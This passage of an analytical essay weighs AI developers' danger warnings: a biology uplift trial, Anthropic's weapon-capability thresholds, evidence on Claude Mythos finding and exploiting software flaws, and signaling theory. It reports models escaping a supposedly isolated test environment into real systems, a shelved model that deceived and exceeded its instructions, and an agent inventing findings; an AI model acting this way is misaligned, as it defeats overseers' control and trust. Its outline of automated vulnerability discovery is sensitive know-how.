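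After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis carries less weight than the main result because they hadn't planned it in advance.

AI users' belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Assembling DNA went badly partly because the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells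 than those who used it less.

### What the null result can show

The trial's null result doesn't rule out an effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The predicted ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's range of uncertainty, so it may be right, but the forecasts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Even with unfiltered models, a stocked laboratory and 156 hours, about 19 in 20 novices failed to complete the central tasks.

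Real attackers would in some ways have a harder time than the trial's participants. They would need to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out, and then combine separate procedures. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA task. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the participants weren't allowed to do.

Kaplan had said only that making a dangerous virus might be possible, and the trial doesn't refute that. The trial does make it unlikely that Opus 4 gave typical novices a large advantage in the laboratory. It can't support the same conclusion about the models of late 2026, because a newer model might avoid the mistakes in DNA sequences that held people back, and users have had more than a year to get better at working with AI. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

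The trial still gives a reason to distrust claims of danger based only on test scores. The mid-2025 models made little measurable difference to beginners, even though they already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. A developer who cites only a higher score on similar benchmarks has not shown that newer models help beginners more. Repeating the trial with current models would provide much better evidence.

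The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial. The researchers consulted the Forum about the design, though it had no authority over the design, and a Forum representative sat on the advisory board that approved publication. The Forum's members' warnings would have been more persuasive if the AI group had done dramatically better, so publication of the result counts a little against the suspicion that the industry publishes only frightening evidence.

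### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic's warnings about biology usually come from comparing a model with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain an existing type of chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

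Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 applied an earlier version of this idea. The company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. It has reasoned similarly since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities, and the company describes its treatment of earlier models as conservative.

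This sensibly reverses the usual burden of proof. If releasing a dangerous model without protection would be a thousand times worse than needlessly protecting a harmless one, protection is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about one in a thousand. A company can therefore treat a model as dangerous while believing that it probably isn't. Hong's trial suggests that Opus 4 may not have been dangerous, at least for the laboratory stages, but Anthropic had to decide whether to protect it before the trial began.

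Anthropic's wording makes it easy to repeat the precaution as if it were a finding. In the summary of its document on Mythos 5.1, the company judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with basic training to synthesise a known weapon. Later in the document, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that the automated tests support the view that this one "may cross" it. An official who reads only the summary will think the company has established that the model passes the threshold, when it has only declined to rule that out.

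A warning of this kind is also hard to prove wrong. If nobody ever uses Claude to make a weapon, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Reports of misuse are ambiguous too. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is some evidence that trained researchers are a concern as well as amateurs. It doesn't establish uplift, which would require knowing what the scientists could have done without Claude.

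The precaution made Anthropic's product worse for ordinary customers. Its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use, passed many harmless biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut these switches by about 85% in testing. The update was expected to help users including people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning without adding such safeguards.

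### The higher threshold

The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-funded team could use such a model to design, test and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Opus 5.5 was only modestly different and still had several of those weaknesses.

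One exercise with Mythos 5.1 came close to the threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists using the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are very few, and a research plan for defending crops is a long way from a working weapon, but the model did partly replace specialists in this exercise.

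In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold either. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but doubts the method. He quotes mixed results from Anthropic. In one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how new its ideas were.

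Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have changed its mind. The numbers rise with each model, and the company then decides whether they have risen enough. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but he fears that someone will eventually find a way round the models' characteristic failures and make them suddenly much more useful. He isn't convinced that the tests would reveal this in advance. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic's case that the model falls below the threshold rests largely on those failures. If a team with its own experts could correct the model's poor judgement, that weakness would no longer be a safeguard.

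### Thresholds and advertising

If Anthropic wanted to impress governments with its biology results, it should claim to have crossed the higher threshold, since states have more use for a model that helps experts develop new weapons than for one that advises amateurs. Instead, it accepts the lower classification, from which officials mainly learn that its product is a hazard, and has repeatedly declined the higher one, which would make the product look like a strategic asset. The tests leave so much to judgement that it could easily have claimed more.

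The estimated help hasn't always been modest, though. When Anthropic (2026) released Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold but said this decision was much less clear than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An intelligence agency reading this would care little whether Anthropic had placed the model above or below the threshold.

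Critics can reply that Anthropic also set the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to its policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But it described Mythos 5 roughly as a model that greatly helps a capable team without replacing its best scientist, which looks closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

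The reply is a good reason not to take "not crossed" at face value, but it fits badly with the charge of advertising. A company that used its thresholds to boast would make them easier to cross. Harder thresholds would help a company sell powerful models without further restrictions, which would tempt it to understate the danger. The same company may have both motives, so nobody can tell from motive alone whether a given result is too high or too low. Anthropic could reduce both suspicions by publishing, before it tests its next model, the results that would count as crossing CB-2, and by letting outsiders check them.

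## Evidence on cyberattack capability

Outsiders can check claims about cyberattacks more directly than claims about biological weapons. Anyone with a program's code can try to reproduce a flaw in it, and testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. By December 2026, outsiders had spent eight months doing both with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic declined to release in April.

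### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic said Mythos was a leap forward in both finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and exploiting them, which means writing an attack that uses a flaw to crash the program, steal data or take control of the computer. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about, nearly all of them without human guidance.

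Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could repair the software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its first 11 partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. In October it opened the cyber abilities of its newer models to security professionals who apply and qualify.

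On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers published supporting evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They describe a simple procedure in which they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then discarded reports that were wrong or trivial.

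The biggest improvement was in exploitation, or turning flaws into working attacks. Mythos did this 181 times with flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded results on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos reached the fifth, full control, on ten targets.

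One of the published examples is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. FFmpeg keeps a table of which section of the picture, or slice, each block of pixels belongs to, and the number 65,535 in that table means "no slice yet". A normal video frame has only a handful of slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536, so that a real slice gets the reserved number. The program then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Automated tests had run the relevant line of code five million times without catching the problem. But Carlini and colleagues say the flaw isn't critical, because it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

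Readers could check very few of the other examples, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing the details of the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from its report on the flaw. Readers can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is right.

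### Why a count isn't enough

In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf criticizes Anthropic for not saying how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't real, and for not comparing it with existing automated security tools. She adds that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking these things themselves.

Anthropic reported that security contractors checked 198 of Claude Mythos's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rests on those 198 reviews, and notes that Anthropic is keen to sell to governments. The contractors saw only reports that had passed the company's filtering. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer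 Bruce Schneier calls the published examples a "highlight reel" and wants to know the rate of false alarms before filtering.

Suppose two scanners each report 1,000 serious vulnerabilities, so both makers can announce that number. The first scanner's reports include 900 real flaws, 600 of them serious, while the second's include 100 real flaws, 20 of them serious. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, finding a serious flaw takes her less than two hours on average with the first scanner and 50 with the second. Attackers also have to check the reports, so the second scanner is much less of a threat.

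By April, Anthropic had looked mainly for memory errors, like the one in FFmpeg, because a standard testing tool can automatically confirm that such errors are real. This keeps false alarms rare, but only for that type of flaw.

How often an AI scanner is right depends on what counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026, an Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and televisions. Anthropic ran the scan on its own machines and doesn't officially say which model the service uses. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, reports that 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem, but that his team accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The other 36 were ordinary bugs. The scanner was therefore right 91% of the time if any real problem counts, but 11% if only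 accepted vulnerabilities do. Some of that gap arose because Stenberg's team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

### Flaws that other people confirmed

In May, Anthropic published the kind of rate Khlaaf had asked for. By then, Mythos had reported 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software that it rated high or critical in severity. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. Of these, they judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

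The later totals are larger but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. These figures cover all Claude models over the previous year, not just Mythos. Confirmed flaws may also include ones that somebody had already reported or that are in code attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic calls the number of repairs a more reliable measure. The software's maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

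The low number of repairs is weak evidence that the reports were bad, because many maintainers are volunteers and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The severity ratings are a bigger problem for Anthropic. About five months into Glasswing, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, also found more withdrawn reports (245) than repaired flaws (202) in the ledger, although Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs at the time.

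Firefox provides the best confirmation from a single project, because Mozilla's own engineers had to fix what the model found. Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic and had early access to the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that one release fixed 271 bugs Mythos had identified, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Throughout 2025, Mozilla had fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Mozilla rates a bug high when it causes a crash that looks dangerous, generally without building an attack to test whether the bug can be exploited. One such bug usually isn't enough to compromise the browser, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have used the bug to take over a computer.

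Anthropic compares the 271 bugs with the 22 that Mozilla fixed after an earlier search with Opus 4.6. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for directing a model, running its tests and rejecting flaws it couldn't reproduce. That system had already found many bugs with Opus 4.6, and Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system. The results of the earlier search also depend on definitions. Carlini and colleagues count all 112 of Opus 4.6's reports as true positives, whereas The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* says Mozilla confirmed 22 as relevant to security.

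### Whether cheaper models could have found them

A model can be very good at finding security flaws without being much better than the tools attackers already have. Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Mythos was an ordinary step forward. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found over 500 exploitable flaws, some decades old. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, an improvement Newport calls "solid incremental progress". He also cites a researcher who noticed that the Firefox attacks worked only with certain security features switched off.

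Newport's other evidence comes from attempts to repeat Anthropic's findings with small, cheap models. He lists a report by the chief executive of Hugging Face and an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort as separate results. One of his readers pointed out that the chief executive was describing Fort's experiment, which Fort ran with his company, AISLE. The sentence Newport quotes from the chief executive appears word for word in AISLE's own account.

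AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding vulnerabilities, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models it tried detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had highlighted. One of those models cost 11 cents per million tokens (chunks of text). But AISLE gave the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos started with the whole program. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* calculated that AISLE's models recognised flawed code in 18 of 18 trials, but also reported flaws in 12 of 18 trials on code without any. At those rates, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, would catch all ten and raise about 6,660 false alarms.

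AISLE then repeated the test without choosing the code by hand. *System Over Model* reports that small models searching entire codebases repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some new bugs. This is a much better answer to Anthropic, though AISLE's product benefits from the conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Academic researchers got a similar result with their own tool. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that the tool, running on a freely downloadable Chinese model, found an encryption library flaw that Mythos had reported first. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39, but the researchers knew that the library contained such a flaw. A company without that knowledge also has to pay for the searches that find nothing, which is why Anthropic spent almost $20,000 on the thousand runs that produced its best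 OpenBSD flaw, although the successful run cost less than $50.

A Mythos scan of curl in May provided the comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf had asked for. Anthropic and Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project to which Anthropic had donated, supplied the model and the scan. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, though Stenberg had expected a long list. His team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he said the model might do better on other software.

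Mythos was at a disadvantage because it scanned curl after other tools had found the easier flaws, but it also missed some of the rest. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was presumably there when Mythos searched.

In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence the same month and was less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on finding vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of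 the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Garrity's later comparison of severity ratings casts some doubt on whether it judges flaws better.

### Tests of complete attacks

The evidence for a leap is much stronger for attacks. In May, Anthropic's researchers wrote that exploitation had worried them more than discovery. Their greatest concern was that Mythos could turn flaws into the parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

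The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. In the second, a model has to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

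The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside them, but that its performance against good defences was not yet known. Mythos at first failed to complete an attack on a second network, which simulates industrial machinery, but later succeeded there too in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed.

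Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos. Much of Mythos's jump above the trend comes from AISI's networks, a benchmark that Anthropic made, and two academic benchmarks whose development Anthropic supported. Anthropic's involvement is a reason for caution about the exact number of months, but AISI's results also indicate a jump. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym, the benchmark in Anthropic's announcement, to be nearly at its ceiling, so a modest gain there is a poor measure of the size of the advance.

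These results make it hard to defend the harshest criticism of Anthropic's dire warnings, which is that they were "pure hype". *Security expert*, a *Washington Examiner* column published on 1 July, reported that view from an expert (Crilly, 2026). By July, a government laboratory had watched the model take over a network, which no model had done before. The column also described Anthropic as presenting itself as the only AI developer that people can trust, and the company may well have been doing that.

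Other developers caught up quickly. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July found a previously unknown flaw and got from a supposedly isolated test environment into the company's working systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame the people who switched off the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them, but the models still broke into real systems. The same month, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone would be able to download. It took over AISI's 32-step network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models now succeeded in six or seven. It was much further behind at writing exploits. In a test with 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, it never managed to run its own code, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20.

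### Attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in real attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre said that they weren't novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

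Breaches by unauthorised access appear to have increased sharply in Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of such breaches in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes those that don't, and reports can arrive long after an intrusion. According to *Newsweek*, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

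These reports are good evidence that attacks rose and that AI helped, but poor evidence that Mythos caused the increase. The British centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The resold access may have included Anthropic's models, so those may have contributed. But Mythos stood out in April for its ability to write attacks on previously unknown flaws, and ordinary good practice, such as installing updates promptly, wouldn't stop most such attacks. If it would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks, they probably relied on less advanced capabilities.

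Attackers had also used AI in earlier cyberattacks without Mythos. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its ordinary coding agent to target about 30 organisations, and it believed they were working for the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The hackers had to check the agent's results by hand because it exaggerated and invented findings.

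### The April claims eight months later

Anthropic was right that Mythos was far better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks, and that other developers would soon have similar abilities. Its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws also looks sound, even on the maintainers' stricter ratings. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws high or critical. About 3,150 of them would be real and keep such a rating if they were as likely to be real as those the firms checked, and if maintainers downgraded them as often as in Garrity's comparison.

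Anthropic overstated how serious many individual flaws were, and it hasn't shown that Mythos was a major advance in finding them. But some of the most alarming claims came from other people. Newport was responding to a *New York Times* column in which Thomas Friedman wrote that making Mythos widely available would let every criminal and terrorist organisation hack any major infrastructure system. AISI's tests don't support such a broad claim.

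Other claims remain unchecked. Anthropic's public ledger covers open-source software, so it can't be used to confirm that Mythos found serious flaws in Windows. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Engineers at an AI company aren't typical beginners, and nobody has published a controlled trial of novices attempting cyberattacks, as has been done for laboratory work in biology. The only public evidence on attacks against defended networks is Senator Warner's second-hand account of a military test.

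No one can say what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to the public in April. The autumn attacks show that criminals quickly use whatever models they can get, which supports the decision to withhold Mythos. But restricting one company's best model didn't prevent a sharp rise in attacks.

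## How to tell a warning from an advertisement

Outsiders eventually checked much of what Anthropic said about Mythos. But officials often have to respond to a warning before outsiders can check it, and nobody can test a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet. In those cases, officials have to rely on what the company says and does. Economists have studied when a listener can learn anything from such words and actions.

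### Words that cost nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy for the speaker to make when it is false as when it is true. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that an expert can use cheap talk to give a decision-maker some information even when the two want different things, but that the expert's messages have to become vaguer as their interests move apart.

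Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while an official considers every level equally likely. She wants her response to match the danger, but the developer wants it to be 10 points stronger, perhaps because alarm helps it win contracts. If she believed the exact numbers the developer reported, it would add 10 to each. Once she started subtracting 10, the developer would add more, and she could soon learn nothing from the numbers.

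The developer can still credibly send two vague messages. It says "low" if the danger is below 30 and "high" if it is above 30, and the official responds with the middle of that range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 30, the developer wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong message. If the developer wants a response at least 25 points stronger than the official does, even these two messages are no longer credible, and the official learns nothing from them.

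If the developer instead fears regulation and wants a response 10 points weaker, the boundary moves from 30 to 70, so "high" now means a danger between 70 and 100. The same word is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from a company that wants officials to stay calm. A warning from Nvidia, whose sales depend on rapid AI development, should alarm an official more than the same warning from a company that profits from alarm.

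Unlike the official in this example, real officials have to guess what the developer wants, and critics and defenders of the AI companies would give them opposite advice.

### Acts that a bluffer would avoid

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains how an act can be more convincing than words. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a diploma. If able people find studying easier, a sufficiently demanding course is worth the effort only for them. Employers can then infer ability from the diploma, even if the course taught nothing useful. Such an act is a costly signal, one that isn't worth imitating for a speaker whose claim is false. A diploma that was hard to get, but equally hard for everyone, wouldn't help employers identify able applicants.

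An official can apply this to a warning by asking how often a developer would do what she has just seen if its model were dangerous, and how often it would if the model were harmless. Suppose she starts with a 0.3 chance that the model is dangerous. This number and those below are illustrative.

| What the official sees | How often a developer with a dangerous model does this | How often a developer with a harmless model does this | Chance that the model is dangerous |
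|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| A warning, and the company withholds the model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| A warning that an outside test supports | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |

Out of 100 such models, 30 are dangerous, and 27 of those come with a warning. The other 70 are harmless, but 56 of them also come with a warning. The official therefore hears 83 warnings, of which 27, or about a third, are true. With these numbers she would learn more from silence, which would lower the chance of danger from 0.3 to about 0.18, because developers with harmless models keep quiet twice as often as developers with dangerous ones.

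Withholding the model helps only a little, because many developers with harmless models would do it too. The outside test helps far more. Even if every developer with a harmless model claimed that it was dangerous, only one in ten of those models would pass the test. The test works because the company doesn't control the result, even though taking it isn't a sacrifice.

### Why withholding a model proves little

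The table may even overstate the value of withholding a model as evidence for a warning. Suppose a company gains $2 billion if officials believe its warning. Withholding a strong, finished model costs it $5 billion in sales, while withholding a weak or unfinished one costs $500 million. The company with the weak model nets $1.5 billion by bluffing. The company with the strong model loses $3 billion, so it will withhold the model only if it also fears the harm or the lawsuits that would follow. This reverses Spence's condition, because withholding costs least for the company whose claim is false.

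Sceptics suspected something like this when Anthropic withheld Mythos in April. They argued that the model may not have been ready to sell, and that publishing its results without releasing it built excitement before the company's share listing. Defenders replied that Anthropic was giving up a lot of revenue. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months with weaker models, so a better one would presumably have sold very well. Some enthusiasts guessed at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but gave no calculation.

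The defenders have the stronger argument, but mainly because the British government's tests showed that Mythos wasn't weak. The model could still have been unfinished in other ways, or too expensive to run for millions of customers, and Anthropic planned to charge its selected partners after their free credits ran out. Anthropic therefore did give up revenue by limiting the release, but less than a full release would have brought in.

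Defenders also point out that Anthropic publishes embarrassing facts about its products. For example, it disclosed that it had accidentally trained against a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering this, and a company that only wanted to look powerful would have little reason to volunteer it. Such an admission is therefore better evidence of candour than another claim of extraordinary ability.

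### A shelved model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The confirmation followed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

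OpenAI gave something up by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But OpenAI still had new products to sell, because it had launched that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, and two more models the week before. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions might also have caused expensive accidents. OpenAI therefore lost less by shelving it than it would have by shelving a reliable model, and an ordinary manufacturer with no interest in catastrophe might have done the same.

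The reason OpenAI gave is more persuasive evidence that it wasn't advertising than the money it lost. A defence ministry wants a powerful system that obeys its operators, and Jain described one that didn't. If OpenAI had wanted a pretext to boast, it could have said the model was too good at hacking. The episode is decent evidence that the company's safety tests can stop a product, but it doesn't help officials much in judging whether OpenAI's larger warnings are true.

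### A delayed model

Anthropic's delay is harder to judge. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. He wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic might extend the delay. The company kept selling its existing models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

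*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay in pretraining is long when only a few months usually separate the leading American developers. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model of AI progress found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Progress slows by far less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

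Lifland estimates how much safety the delay adds, while Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position in the race. Customers may get the next model six weeks later even if the research behind it loses only a few days. But a company whose research barely slows down keeps most of its lead, so a developer that didn't believe its own warnings could accept the same delay.

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that if the company used the announcement as cover to race ahead, somebody inside would expose it. That is plausible, since Anthropic's employees have criticised it in public. But if the pause was real and happened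 to suit the company's schedule, there would be no lie for whistleblowers to expose.

Moving staff is probably the bigger sacrifice in the announcement. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people are scarce, and the company loses their work on new capabilities while they are away. Hundreds of colleagues would also notice if they went back.

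Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland thinks this wait would matter more than the pretraining delay if the company kept it up while AI research was accelerating. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

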